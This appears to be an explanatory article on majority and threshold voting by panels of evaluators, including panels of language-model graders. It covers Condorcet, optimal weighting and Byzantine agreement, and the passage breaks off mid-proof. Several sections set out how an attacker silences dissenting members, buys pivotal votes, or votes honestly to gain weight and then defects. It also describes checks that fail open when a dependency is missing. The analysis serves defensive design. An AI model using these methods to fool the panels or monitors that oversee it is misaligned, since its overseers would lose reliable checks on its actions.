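# Majority and threshold voting by panels of evaluators, and how it can be manipulated

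## How a panel's votes become a decision

A panel of evaluators is a group whose members judge the same item separately, with a counting rule to combine their verdicts into one decision. Examples include appeal judges voting on whether to rehear a case, committees that vet investment projects, servers that decide which machines belong in an anonymity network and, more recently, sets of language models that grade another model's answers. The usual counting rule is majority voting or, more generally, threshold voting, in which the panel acts when enough members cast the same vote. Institutions use panels because a single judge can make mistakes, take a bribe or be unavailable. But someone who wants a particular result can exploit the counting rule, often through a detail that the people who wrote it did not consider.

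### The parts of a panel decision

A panel has *n* members. A member, or evaluator, can be a person, an organisation, a server or a model, as long as it gives its own verdict. In many systems, the members vote on whether to attach a flag, which is a yes-or-no label, to an item. A warning flag restricts the item, and a permission flag grants it something.

A panel's decision is binding only if it controls a gate, a step that cannot go ahead unless the panel's combined verdict allows it. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a monograph on language-model systems that write and change software, Jarmak (2026) distinguishes an effective gate from an advisory review, in which a reviewer can record a rejection but the action can still go ahead. One of Jarmak's own systems had an approval queue for commands that needed a human decision, but scripts bypassed the queue when components were missing.

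A panel can accept a bad item (a false pass) or reject a good one (a false block). In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) studied the trade-off between these errors in organisations that screen projects. In their model, each of *n* members approves or rejects a project, and the committee accepts it if the number of approvals reaches a threshold, *k*. Raising *k* while *n* stays fixed makes the committee less likely to accept any project, good or bad, so false passes become rarer and false blocks more common. Adding members while *k* stays fixed has the opposite effect, because the *k* approvals can come from more people. The best *k* depends on how common bad items are, how harmful each error is, and which error the members are more prone to make.

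The letter *p* stands for the probability that an honest member judges an item correctly. Sometimes a member needs one value of *p* for defective items and another for sound ones. Jarmak imagines a grader that catches 32 of 40 defective items and wrongly flags 12 of 80 sound ones, so its *p* is 0.80 on defective items and 0.85 on sound ones. Its overall accuracy would change with the mix of items even if the grader stayed the same. Many graders also score an item first and then vote according to a cut-off on the score. Each member has its own cut-off, which affects its *p* and is separate from the panel's threshold *k*.

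### Approvals and objections

A threshold of *k* votes needs to specify whether it counts approvals or objections, because a rule such as "any one member suffices" has opposite meanings in the two cases. If the rule counts approvals, a single yes lets the item through, so a bad item passes as soon as one member errs or sells a vote. If it counts objections, a single no stops the item, so a bad item passes only when all *n* members fail to object. Sah and Stiglitz call an organisation that accepts a project once any one member approves it a polyarchy, and contrast it with a hierarchy, where a project needs approval at each successive level.

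When every member of a panel votes yes or no, a rule that requires *k* of *n* members to approve an item is the same as one that requires *n* − *k* + 1 objections to stop it. On a panel of nine, for example, requiring three approvals to pass an item is the same as requiring seven objections to stop it. The two rules can give different results when a vote is missing. Suppose that four of the nine approve, three object and two are silent. The item fails if it needs five approvals to pass, but passes if it takes five objections to stop it.

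A member who votes yes on a permission flag approves of the item, while a member who votes yes on a warning flag objects to it. If the panel needs five yes votes to attach either kind of flag, members who don't vote make both kinds harder to attach. This can leave a good item without its permission or a bad item without its warning.

### A majority of whom

Vermeule (2005), in *Absolute Voting Rules*, observes that a voting rule needs both a fraction and something to take the fraction of. "A majority" means more than half. Robert's Rules of Order's *Frequently Asked Questions* warn against the popular gloss "50 percent plus one". Nine of 17 votes is a majority, although half of 17 plus one is 9½. The word "majority" does not specify the counting base, which is the group of members from whom the rule requires a majority.

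On a panel of nine, for example, three members vote yes on a flag and two vote no. Two others send in their votes but leave this flag blank, and the remaining two send nothing.

| Counting base | Size here | Yes votes needed | Three yes votes | Effect of a blank | Effect of a missing vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All members | 9 | 5 | Flag not attached | Same as a no | Same as a no |
| Members whose votes arrived | 7 | 4 | Flag not attached | Same as a no | None |
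| Members who vote on this flag | 5 | 3 | Flag attached | None | None |

Courts and legislatures have had to choose among these bases, sometimes after the vote. Vermeule cites an Alabama Supreme Court judge who found three possible readings of a clause in the state's constitution that requires "a majority of each house" to pass a bill. The lower house has 105 members. If the clause refers to all members, a bill needs 53 votes. If it refers to members present, and only the quorum of 53 are present, a bill needs 27. If it refers to members present and voting, and 38 of those 53 abstain, a bill can pass by ten votes to five.

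A vote can pass or fail depending on whether the threshold is a share of all members or only of those taking part. The United States Senate approved the Twelfth Amendment by 22 votes to 10 when it had 34 members. That was enough only because the Senate required two thirds of those voting; two thirds of all members would have been 23 votes. In *Lewis v. University of Pittsburgh*, five of the eight available judges on a federal appeals court wanted the full court to hear the case, but the request failed because the court's rule required a majority of all ten judges.

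The group from which a majority is counted can matter more than the fraction required. Vermeule gives the example of a 100-member body in which 51 members attend and vote. A simple majority of those voting is 26, and a two-thirds majority is 34. A simple majority of all members is 51, so everyone present would have to vote in favor.

Laruelle and Valenciano (2010), in *Majorities with a Quorum*, found all three bases in use in European parliaments. The Swedish parliament compares yes votes with no votes, the Finnish one requires a majority of those present, and the Spanish Congress requires a majority of all its members for certain important laws. They also define a fourth base, which includes absent members but excludes those who abstain. An absence then counts as a no, and an abstention has no effect. They knew of no parliament that used it.

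The counting base, meaning the set of servers out of which a majority is calculated, proved to matter for security in Tor, a network of relay servers that conceals who is communicating with whom. *Voting on the Tor Directory System* (Mathewson, 2006) noted that requiring a majority of only those servers that vote on a flag gives attackers a reason to knock dissenting servers offline. The Tor Project's current specification, *Computing a consensus from a set of votes*, still uses different bases for different questions and concedes that its use of "majority" is "potentially confusing".

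Scholars disagree about whether a decision should require a majority of all members or only of votes cast. *Absolute Majority Rules* (Vermeule, 2007) argues that under plausible conditions a majority of all members is the better rule, because it protects the majority against minorities that vote strategically. *The Properties of Simple Vs. Absolute Majority Rule* (Dougherty and Edward, 2010) attributes the difference between the rules to how they treat absences and abstentions. An earlier manuscript by Dougherty and Edward, as Vermeule reports it, found a majority of votes cast better by most measures of the voters' welfare, but it assumed that people who stay away do so sincerely. That assumption fails on a panel that somebody is trying to manipulate, so the case for counting all members seems stronger there, although honest absences then obstruct decisions too.

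### No votes, abstentions and missing votes

A member who does not vote yes may have voted no, abstained, or sent nothing. A no vote is a verdict, while an abstention is a message that gives no verdict on the question, perhaps because the member lacks the evidence or does not judge questions of that kind. If no message arrives, the vote is missing. In the terms used for attacks, that member is disabled, whether the cause is a breakdown, an attack, removal from the panel or denied access to what it had to judge. The number of disabled members is *d*.

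One member moving between these categories can reverse a result. In Vermeule's example, a body of twelve splits six to six, and the proposal fails because a tie favours the status quo. If one opponent then abstains, the proposal passes six to five under a majority of votes cast, though it has gained no supporters. It still fails under a majority of all members, which requires seven votes.

Outsiders often find it hard to tell why a vote is missing. Jeremy Bentham complained that a deputy who is afraid to vote either for or against a bad measure can stay home and keep his reputation. Vermeule adds that when the required share is calculated from all members, an absent member helps defeat the measure and can still claim to have had other business. On a panel of machines, the other servers may be unable to distinguish a crashed server from one under attack.

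A compromised member is one whose vote the attacker chooses, and *c* is the number of such members. Their votes arrive on time and in the right form, and cannot be told apart from honest votes by counting alone. The attacker can also order a compromised member to abstain or stay silent, which has the same effect as disabling it. So *d* counts only the members that have failed, or that the attacker has silenced without controlling them.

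### Quorums and pivotal votes

A quorum is the minimum number of members who must take part for a decision to be valid. Vermeule explains that a quorum depends on how many members take part, while a voting rule depends on how they vote. Quorums are meant to stop a few members from deciding for everyone, but they do this imperfectly. If 51 members of a hundred-member body attend, they satisfy a majority quorum and can pass a measure by 26 to 25, even though the full body might have rejected it by 74 to 26.

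A quorum can also give opponents a reason to stay away. Under the rule that Laruelle and Valenciano give for the Austrian parliament, more than half of the members must vote yes or no, and the yes votes must outnumber the no votes. On a panel of nine using this rule, a proposal with four yes votes and one no vote passes, because five members have taken part. If the lone opponent stays away, only four have taken part and the proposal fails. Laruelle and Valenciano show that a supporter never has a reason to do anything except vote yes, whereas an opponent's best move under such a quorum depends on what the others do. Some referendums in Germany instead require a minimum number of yes votes, so an opponent gains nothing by staying away.

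A vote is pivotal if changing it would change the panel's decision. On a panel of nine that needs five approvals, if the result is five to four in favour, each of the five yes votes is pivotal and none of the no votes are. At six to three, no single vote is pivotal. Under Robert's Rules of Order, the chair of a large assembly takes part in an open vote only when the chair's vote will affect the result, for instance by breaking a tie in favour of a motion or by creating a tie when the motion is one vote ahead. Pivotal votes are the ones worth buying or silencing for an attacker, and a close vote has more of them than a lopsided one.

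### When the panel cannot decide

Sometimes a count has no valid result because the quorum fails or too few votes arrive. A gate fails closed if it then blocks the item, and fails open if it lets the item through. Mathewson's proposal for Tor fails closed. If a user's software has no directory signed by more than half of the servers it recognises, it warns the user and does not run.

Systems can fail open without anyone having chosen it. Jarmak describes a check that blocked any change to the code until programmers' tools had reproduced a fault. When another program that the check depended on was missing, it stopped enforcing anything. Jarmak proposes removing each component that a check depends on, in a contained environment, and testing whether a rejected action is still blocked on every route.

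If a panel fails closed, an attacker who can silence enough members can halt everything that has to pass the gate, including good items. Jarmak accepts that delay is sometimes more dangerous than the action under review, and would allow an emergency bypass if it records who used it and why. A panel can also decline to decide even when every vote has arrived. Jarmak recommends that panels of language models do this when there is too little evidence for the leading answer or the vote is unstable, and that the case then go to a slower check or a person.

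### What an attacker wants and can do

An attacker wants either to get a bad item approved or to get a good item blocked. The two basic methods are disabling panel members and compromising them. How well each method works depends on the voting threshold and the base it is calculated from.

Suppose a panel of nine needs five approvals to pass an item, however many members vote, and every honest member judges correctly. To pass a bad item, an attacker must compromise five members. Disabling members doesn't help, because a missing vote doesn't count as an approval. To block a good item, the attacker must disable or compromise five members, in any combination, so that at most four approvals remain.

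Now suppose the base is the members who vote, and honest members can make mistakes. Four of the nine wrongly approve a bad item and five object, so the item fails. If the attacker disables two of the objectors, the item passes four to three, although *c* is zero and no member has changed its mind. With all nine members as the base, four approvals would still be one short of a majority. The attack worked only because four honest members had made a mistake. How often that many do so depends on *p* and on whether members tend to make mistakes on the same items.

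## Honest members who err independently (1785 to 1984)

The first theorem about how often a panel of honest but fallible members reaches the right decision comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher. In his *Essai sur l’application de l’analyse à la probabilité des décisions* (1785), he analysed majority decisions mathematically and looked for ways to make them more reliable. Scholars then largely forgot the work until Duncan Black rediscovered it in 1958, according to *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983).

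### Condorcet's jury theorem

Grofman and colleagues list five assumptions behind the theorem. There are two possible verdicts, and only one is correct. Before anyone votes, each verdict is equally likely to be correct. The panel decides by simple majority. All members have the same probability *p* of voting correctly. They err independently, so one member's mistake gives no clue about whether the others are mistaken.

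Under these assumptions, if *p* is above one half, a larger panel is more likely to be right, and its accuracy approaches certainty as it grows. If *p* is below one half, a larger panel is more likely to be wrong, and its accuracy falls towards zero. At exactly one half, size makes no difference. For an odd number of members *n*, the probability that the majority is right is

P(n) = Σ C(n, h) pʰ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʰ, summed from h = (n + 1)/2 to h = n.

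Here C(n, h) is the number of ways to choose *h* members out of *n*, and each term is the probability that exactly *h* members are right. If nine members are each right 70% of the time, exactly five are right on 17.2% of items and exactly six on 26.7%. Adding the terms for seven, eight and nine brings the total to 90.1%, which is how often the majority is right. With three such members, the majority would be right 78.4% of the time.

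To see why size helps, suppose two members join a panel of seven. They can change the result only if the seven split four to three. If three of the seven were right and both newcomers are right, a wrong decision becomes right. If four were right and both newcomers are wrong, a right decision becomes wrong. With *p* at 0.7, the first case occurs 4.76% of the time and the second 2.04%, so accuracy rises from 87.4% to 90.1%. The ratio of the two probabilities is always *p* to 1 − *p*, so adding members lowers accuracy when *p* is below one half. Nine members who are each right 30% of the time reach the right decision on only 9.9% of items.

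The same formula shows how much an attacker can gain from honest mistakes. Suppose nine members each judge bad items correctly 70% of the time, and the rule counts only votes cast. Without an attack, they pass 9.9% of bad items. An attacker who knows which members will object, and can silence two of them, can also pass every bad item that exactly four members approve by mistake. This raises the share of bad items passed to 27.0%.

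Members of real panels differ in ability. Grofman and colleagues report that a very large panel is still almost certain to be right if its members' average *p* is above one half. A small panel with such an average can be wrong more often than right. For example, three members with accuracies of 1, 0.28 and 0.28 have an average of 0.52, but their majority is right only 48.2% of the time. Independence is also hard to achieve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that members who share evidence tend to err together.

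### Missing bad items and blocking good ones

A member's overall accuracy, *p*, can be above one half even if the member misses most bad items. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of the theorem that requires each member to be right more often than wrong both when the defendant is guilty and when the defendant is innocent. If each member clears 95% of good items but catches only 40% of bad ones, and half of all items are bad, each member is right 67.5% of the time. But a majority vote of nine such members catches only 26.7% of the bad items.

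Lowering the threshold fixes much of the problem. If three flags are enough to block an item, the same nine members catch 76.8% of bad items and block 0.84% of good ones. An accuracy of one half matters only because a simple majority sets the threshold at half the votes. A panel needs members who flag bad items more often than good ones. If their errors are independent, a large enough panel could make both missed bad items and blocked good ones rare by setting its threshold anywhere between those two rates, here 5% and 40% of the members.

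In the following table, each of nine members catches a bad item with probability 0.7 and wrongly flags a good one with probability 0.05. The panel blocks an item when at least *k* members flag it. The last two columns apply the results to 10,000 items, of which 100 are bad.

| Flags needed (*k*) | Bad items caught | Good items blocked | Bad items let through, of 100 | Good items blocked, of 9,900 |
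|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.998% | 37.0% | 0.002 | 3,661 |
| 2 | 99.96% | 7.1% | 0.04 | 705 |
| 3 | 99.6% | 0.84% | 0.4 | 83 |
| 4 | 97.5% | 0.06% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 5 | 90.1% | 0.003% | 9.9 | 0.3 |

A simple majority (*k* = 5) lets through about one bad item in ten. Lowering the threshold to three flags cuts these misses by a factor of 23 and still blocks fewer than one good item in a hundred. If a single flag is enough, the panel misses almost nothing but blocks more than a third of the good items, because a false alarm from any of the nine members blocks an item.

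Changing *k* alone reduces one error but increases the other, while a larger panel can reduce both. Fifteen members with the same error rates and a threshold of five, again one third of the panel, would miss 0.07% of bad items and block 0.06% of good ones. Grofman and colleagues describe a similar result for juries, found by Gelfand and Solomon in 1973. Under majority rule, twelve competent jurors free fewer guilty defendants and convict fewer innocent ones than six do.

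### How costs and base rates determine the threshold

The best *k* in the example depends on how the votes change the odds that an item is bad. Each flag multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.05, or 14. Each member who does not flag the item multiplies the odds by 0.3/0.95, or about 0.32. Two flags out of nine therefore multiply the odds by 0.06, three by 2.7 and four by 121. The panel should block an item when the resulting odds, multiplied by how many times worse a false pass is than a false block, are greater than one.

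If the base rate (the share of items that are bad) is 1%, the odds before the vote are 1 to 99. Four flags raise them to about 1.2 to 1, so *k* = 4 is best when the two errors are equally serious. That threshold produces about nine errors per 10,000 items, compared with 83 for *k* = 3 and ten for *k* = 5. If a false pass is 100 times as serious as a false block, three flags should be enough, and if it is 10,000 times as serious, two should be. The best threshold changes from four to three when a false pass is about 36 times as serious, and from three to two at about 1,600 times, so a rough estimate of this ratio is often enough.

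Nitzan and Paroush (1984), in *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision*, derived a general rule from the same reasoning. They assumed that each member is equally accurate whichever verdict is correct, which is not true of the members in the table. When all members also have the same *p*, the share of votes that a panel should require before it blocks an item is

½ [1 + (γ + δ)/(nβ)].

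Here β is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), γ is the logarithm of the odds that the item is good, and δ is the logarithm of the ratio of the harm from a false block to the harm from a false pass. For nine members with *p* = 0.7, when 95% of items are good and the errors are equally harmful, the formula gives 69%, so the panel should require seven flags. If a false pass is 19 times as harmful as a false block, γ and δ cancel and a simple majority is best.

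The required share moves towards one half as the panel grows, because *n* is in the denominator. Nitzan and Paroush (1984), in *Are qualified majority rules special?*, examined how panel size, ability and a bias towards the status quo combine to produce some of the common special majorities.

Sometimes the panel's votes should not affect the decision. A unanimous vote to block by nine members with *p* at 0.7 multiplies the odds that an item is bad by about 2,050. If there is less than one bad item for every 2,050 good ones, and the two errors are equally serious, even that vote should not block the item, because it is more likely to be wrong than right. Nitzan and Paroush conclude that a decision maker in this position should act without consulting the panel.

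The base rate is often unknown, but the panel's past decisions can help to estimate it. Siméon Denis Poisson included the probability that a defendant is guilty in his 1837 study of criminal juries. Later researchers built on his model to calculate both the jurors' accuracy and the proportion of defendants who are guilty from the rates of conviction and acquittal alone, as Grofman and colleagues summarise. The calculation assumes that jurors are equally accurate and err independently, and that the rule for turning their first votes into a verdict is known. An estimate based on past cases can also fail when a panel is under attack, because an attacker can submit many more bad items than the panel has seen before.

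### May's case for simple majority

May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, gave an argument for majority rule that does not depend on accuracy. He considered a group choosing between two options, in which each member prefers one, prefers the other or is indifferent. Simple majority is the only rule that meets all four of his conditions:

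- Every combination of votes produces a definite result, which may be a tie.
- Exchanging two members' votes does not change the result (anonymity).
- If every member switches sides, the result switches too (neutrality).
- An option that is winning or tied must win if one member changes his or her vote in its favour (positive responsiveness). A lecture from the University of Georgia explains this with a candidate who gains votes without losing any.

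May's rule compares the votes for the two options and ignores indifferent members, so a majority of votes cast decides. Tor used the same kind of counting base, which gave attackers a reason to knock dissenting servers offline. Requiring a majority of all members would violate neutrality, because blank votes would count against the proposal.

May's theorem concerns preferences, so it does not consider whether an answer is correct or what harm a wrong one might do. When a panel decides which items to let through, neutrality is often undesirable. Suppose a panel of nine blocks any item that at least three members flag. It blocks an item that three members flag and six clear, and it still blocks the item if all nine switch sides, so that six flag it and three clear it. This rule violates neutrality, though it satisfies May's other conditions.

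Requiring neutrality can increase the harm from errors. In the table's example, if a false pass does 100 times as much harm as a false block, the errors under a threshold of three do as much harm as 126 false blocks per 10,000 items, compared with 988 under a simple majority. Nitzan and Paroush point out that neutrality adds no harm when the two verdicts are equally likely to be correct and the two errors are equally harmful. Those conditions seldom hold for a panel that screens for rare but dangerous items.

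### Optimal weights

Anonymity also has a cost if some members are known to be better judges than others. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, studied the best rule for members with a common goal but different abilities. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, present the same result. If members err independently, the two verdicts are equally likely and the two errors are equally costly, the panel is right most often when each vote has a weight proportional to

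log(p/(1 − p)).

The panel then chooses the verdict with the greater total weight. After proving the theorem, Shapley and Grofman learned that it was already known in other fields. The earlier works they cite include William Pierce's 1961 thesis on making digital systems reliable.

The formula follows from how independent evidence combines. A member with *p* = 0.9 who votes for a verdict multiplies the odds in its favour by 9, while a member with *p* = 0.6 multiplies them by 1.5. Five members at 0.6 who agree therefore multiply the odds by about 7.6, and six by about 11.4, so one member at 0.9 outweighs five at 0.6 but not six. Taking logarithms turns these multiplications into sums, so the panel can add up the weights. A member who is right half the time has a weight of zero. One who is usually wrong has a negative weight, because that member's vote is evidence for the opposite verdict.

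Shapley and Grofman give the example of a panel with accuracies of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. With equal votes, the panel is right 87.7% of the time, less often than either of its two best members alone. Optimal weights raise this to 92.7%. Under these weights, the two best members decide when they agree, and a majority of the other three decides when they disagree. Many different sets of weights produce this same rule, because the result depends only on which groups of members can outvote the rest.

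Grofman and colleagues describe a way to estimate each member's accuracy without an answer key, by counting how often that member agrees with the majority. They also report, from then-unpublished work, that optimal weights do not seem to improve much on simple majority in large groups. The case for weighting is therefore strongest on small panels with members whose accuracy differs widely.

### What weighting costs in security

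An attacker can use unequal weights to choose whom to target. On a panel with one member who is right with probability 0.9 and five who are right with probability 0.6, the optimal rule lets the best member decide every case, so an attacker needs to compromise only that member. With equal votes, the attacker would need four of the six to be sure of a majority.

In Shapley and Grofman's panel of five, weighting the votes makes the panel more accurate under some attacks and less accurate under others. The table below shows how often the panel is right if compromised members always vote for the wrong verdict and the others remain honest.

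| Compromised members | Equal votes | Optimal weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7% | 92.7% |
| One at 0.6 | 74.5% | 87.5% |
| One at 0.9 | 60.5% | 58.3% |
| Both at 0.9 | 21.6% | 0% |

If the weaker members are the easiest to bribe or break into, weighting makes the panel safer. If an attacker can reach the two best members, equal votes are better, because the other three can still outvote them. The right choice depends on how well each member is protected, which *p* does not measure.

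Equal votes can keep a panel from depending entirely on one person or machine, with little loss of accuracy. Another of Shapley and Grofman's examples has three members with accuracies of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70. The optimal rule lets the third member decide alone and is right 70% of the time. A simple majority is right 67.3% of the time, but an attacker must compromise two members to control it, rather than one.

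An attacker can also exploit estimated weights, because the formula assumes that each member's *p* is stable. A compromised member can vote honestly on unimportant items until it has a high weight, then vote as the attacker wishes on the one that matters. If the panel measures accuracy by agreement with the majority, several compromised members can also raise one another's scores by voting together.

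Shapley and Grofman briefly considered an opponent who can deceive or bribe one voter. One of three members is certain to be wrong, but nobody knows which, and each of the others is right with probability *r*. If *r* is 0.9, a simple majority is right 81% of the time. Since one member is always wrong, a unanimous vote must be wrong too. A rule that follows the majority when the panel splits but reverses a unanimous vote does slightly better, at 82%. But if the compromised member learns of the rule and starts voting for the correct verdict, the panel reverses a correct unanimous vote whenever both honest members are right, and its accuracy falls to 18%.

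## Members that fail or lie (1980s)

The mathematician John von Neumann's 1952 lectures, published as *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (von Neumann, 1956), applied majority voting to machines made of unreliable parts. He treated the parts' errors much as Condorcet had treated those of jurors. In his model, as Gács (1986) describes it, each component fails with a constant probability. Several copies of a component do the same job, and a "majority organ" passes on the value that most of them produce. If each copy fails once in 200 operations, three copies and a perfect majority organ would be wrong about once in 13,000. But the organ can fail too, so von Neumann replaced each wire with a bundle and read the result from whether nearly all or very few of the bundle's wires carried a signal.

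A fixed probability of failure is a poor description of an attacker, who can make members fail at the worst moment. It is also of little use for faults that nobody foresaw. Lincoln and Rushby (1993), in *A Formally Verified Algorithm for Interactive Consistency Under a Hybrid Fault Model*, explain that a design built around a list of known faults can fail when an unlisted one occurs. A design that assumes nothing about how faulty parts behave avoids this, but needs more parts for each fault it tolerates. In the 1980s, computer scientists worked out how many more parts a panel needs to work every time, even if up to *c* members send whatever does the most harm and up to *d* send nothing.

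### A trusted counter

In the simplest case, an attacker cannot tamper with the counter, which collects the votes of *n* members and attaches a flag if at least *k* vote yes. This case also assumes that every honest member whose vote arrives has reached the correct verdict.

If an item should not have the flag, only the *c* compromised members vote for it. To keep the flag off, *k* must be at least *c* + 1. If the item should have the flag, the compromised members vote no and the *d* disabled members send nothing, which leaves *n* − *c* − *d* yes votes. To attach the flag, *k* can be no higher than that. A threshold that meets both conditions exists only if *c* + 1 is no greater than *n* − *c* − *d*, which means that

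n ≥ 2c + d + 1.

A compromised member counts twice as much as a disabled one in this bound, because it adds a vote to the wrong side as well as removing one from the correct side.

Suppose a panel of nine has two compromised members and three disabled ones. The bound requires eight members, so nine are enough, and the threshold *k* can be 3 or 4. Requiring a majority of all nine would fail, because that takes five votes and only four members can cast honest ones. The table shows what each threshold can withstand on a panel of nine.

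| Threshold (*k*) | Most compromised members without a false flag | Most compromised and disabled members, in total, with true flags still attached |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 5 | 3 |

A threshold of three is better if the attacker is more likely to silence another member, and a threshold of four is better if false flags are the greater danger. With *k* = 4, three compromised members could not attach a false flag, but if three members were disabled, the panel could no longer attach a true one.

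The panel could instead require a majority of the votes that arrive, so nobody would need to know *c* and *d* in advance to choose *k*. In the example, six arrive and four are enough. The correct side wins whenever *n* − *c* − *d* is greater than *c*, the same bound as before. Lincoln and Rushby use an equivalent inequality in a proof about voters that discard missing values.

The two rules fail differently when an attack exceeds the bound. If the attacker disables six of the nine members and controls two others, only one honest vote arrives. The panel then cannot attach any flag, true or false, under a fixed threshold of three, but the two compromised members can attach any flag they like under a majority of arriving votes. A fixed threshold is therefore safer for a permission flag, where the worst error is to attach it wrongly. Neither rule is safe for a warning flag, because the attacker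 can keep it off a bad item under both.

### When every member counts for itself

A trusted counter is a single point of failure, so many systems have each member collect and count the votes itself. A compromised member can then equivocate, which means sending different votes to different recipients in the same round. For example, if A votes yes, B votes no, and C sends yes to A and no to B, then A counts two votes to one for yes and B counts two to one for no. A and B reach opposite decisions even though both followed the rule.

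Equivocation does no harm when all honest members vote the same way and *k* lies within the limits above. Each member's count then includes all the honest votes that arrived and at most *c* false ones. Equivocation can do harm when honest votes differ, or when only one member has the information the others need.

Engineers ran into this problem at SRI International while designing SIFT, a computer for controlling aircraft. SIFT's processors had to agree on the time, on sensor readings and on the results of diagnostic tests. In *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980) admit that the early design "naively assumed" that simple majority voting could handle all three. In a later note on the paper, Lamport recalled that people generally believed at the time that a system of three processors could tolerate one faulty processor.

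Equivocation can result from an ordinary fault as well as from malice. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) point out that processors can get different readings even when they are all connected to the same sensor wire to prevent this. A faulty sensor can send a weak signal that some processors read as 0 and others as 1.

Lamport and colleagues described the problem as one of generals who have surrounded a city and can communicate only by messenger. One general, the commander, sends an order to the others, his lieutenants. Any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. A solution must meet two conditions:

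- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order he sent.

A panel can use a solution to this problem to share its votes. Each member in turn acts as commander and sends its own vote to the rest. At the end, all honest members have the same list of votes, so they reach the same decision if they apply the same counting rule. A compromised member can still vote as it likes, but every honest member records the same vote for it.

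### Why three members cannot tolerate one traitor

No procedure can meet both conditions when three generals send unsigned messages and one of them is a traitor. A comparison of three situations involving the two lieutenants, A and B, shows why.

1. The commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to attack. B is a traitor and tells A that his order was to retreat. A must attack, because he has to obey a loyal commander.
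2. The commander is a traitor. He orders A to attack and B to retreat. B is loyal and truthfully tells A that his order was to retreat. A has received the same messages as in situation 1, so he attacks.
3. The commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to retreat. A is a traitor and tells B that his order was to attack. B must retreat.

In situation 2, B receives an order to retreat, but A reports receiving an order to attack. B would receive the same messages in situation 3, so he retreats. A attacks while B retreats, although both are loyal, so the procedure fails.

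Further messages do not help, because the traitor can keep sending each lieutenant whatever that lieutenant would receive in the other situation. Pease and colleagues proved that the result holds even with unlimited rounds.

The result extends to larger panels, where *f* is the number of members that may be faulty in any way. Suppose some procedure allowed 3*f* generals to cope with *f* traitors. Three generals could then use it by each acting out *f* of the roles. A single traitor among the three would control only *f* roles, so the procedure would work. But no procedure lets three generals cope with one traitor, so none can let 3*f* generals cope with *f* traitors. The panel therefore needs at least 3*f* + 1 members.

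Requiring only approximate agreement does not make the problem easier. Lamport and colleagues found that more than two thirds of the generals must be loyal even if they need only attack within ten minutes of one another. Panels that average scores rather than count votes can therefore have the same difficulty.

### How four members can tolerate one

With four members and one fault, two rounds of messages are enough. In the first round, each member sends its vote to the other three. In the second, each member passes on the votes it received. Each member then has three reports of every other member's vote, one direct and two relayed, and records the value that at least two reports give. If no two reports agree, it records a blank.

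If the sender is honest, each honest recipient gets the correct vote from the sender and from the other honest recipient, so at least two of its three reports are correct whatever the faulty member says. If the sender is faulty, the other three members are all honest and relay what they received. If the sender tells two of them yes and one no, all three end up with two reports of yes and one of no, so they all record yes.

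Tolerating *f* faults takes *f* + 1 rounds and at least 3*f* + 1 members. A panel of nine can therefore tolerate two arbitrary faults, and needs a tenth member to tolerate three. By the formula Lamport and colleagues give, sharing a single vote can take 6 messages in the last round with four members and one fault, 120 with seven members and two faults, and 3,024 with ten members and three faults. They also cite a proof by Fischer and Lynch that every solution must wait for messages that have passed through *f* intermediaries.

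### Signatures and time limits

Signatures prevent the lie that the three-general argument depends on. If the commander signs his orders and nobody can forge his signature, B cannot invent an order to retreat in situation 1. In situation 2, A and B show each other their signed orders. Each then has two contradictory orders signed by the commander, so both know that he is a traitor, and both can follow a default order such as retreat.

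With more members, a traitor could keep a second signed order hidden and show it to one honest member at the last moment. The procedure prevents this by requiring everyone who passes on an order to sign it too. After *f* + 1 rounds, a newly revealed order must carry *f* + 1 signatures. At most *f* of the signers are traitors, so at least one is honest and has already shown the order to everyone else. Votes also need serial numbers, because an attacker could otherwise reuse an honest member's signed vote in a later decision.

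With signatures, honest members can agree on the list of votes no matter how many of the others are faulty, but Lamport's later note gives 2*f* + 1 as the number of members needed. That figure is probably more useful for a panel that decides by majority, because honest members must still outnumber the liars even after agreeing on the list. If *c* members lie and *d* are silent, every honest member records the same false votes and the same blanks, so 2*c* + *d* + 1 members are enough, as with a trusted counter.

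These procedures require members to recognise when a vote is not coming. Lamport and colleagues explain that members need a time limit for this, which depends on a known maximum message delay and on clocks that stay roughly synchronised. Without these conditions, a member cannot tell whether another has stopped or is just slow.

### When messages can be late

If delays have no limit, a panel whose members follow fixed rules cannot guarantee a decision, even when only one member may crash. Dolev, Dwork and Stockmeyer, in *On the Minimal Synchronism Needed for Distributed Consensus*, attribute this result to Fischer and colleagues and extend it to cases where other time limits are missing.

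Real networks usually fall between the two extremes. Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer (1988), in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, defined two intermediate cases. In one, message delay has a maximum, but nobody knows it. In the other, the members know the maximum, but it holds only after some unknown time, and earlier messages may arrive late or never. The following table gives the smallest panels that can reach agreement despite *f* faults.

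| Fault | Known maximum delay | Partial synchrony | No maximum delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members stop, or lose messages | Any size | 2*f* + 1 | Impossible |
| Members lie, but cannot forge signatures | Any size | 3*f* + 1 | Impossible |
| Members lie, and there are no signatures | 3*f* + 1 | 3*f* + 1 | Impossible |

Under partial synchrony, signatures no longer reduce the number of members required. The proof splits a panel of 3*f* members into groups P, Q and R of *f* members each, and again compares three situations.

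1. Everyone in P and Q starts with no, and R has crashed. P and Q cannot wait indefinitely for R, so they eventually decide. They must decide no, because R may only be slow and may also have started with no.
2. Everyone in Q and R starts with yes, and P has crashed. By the same reasoning, Q and R decide yes.
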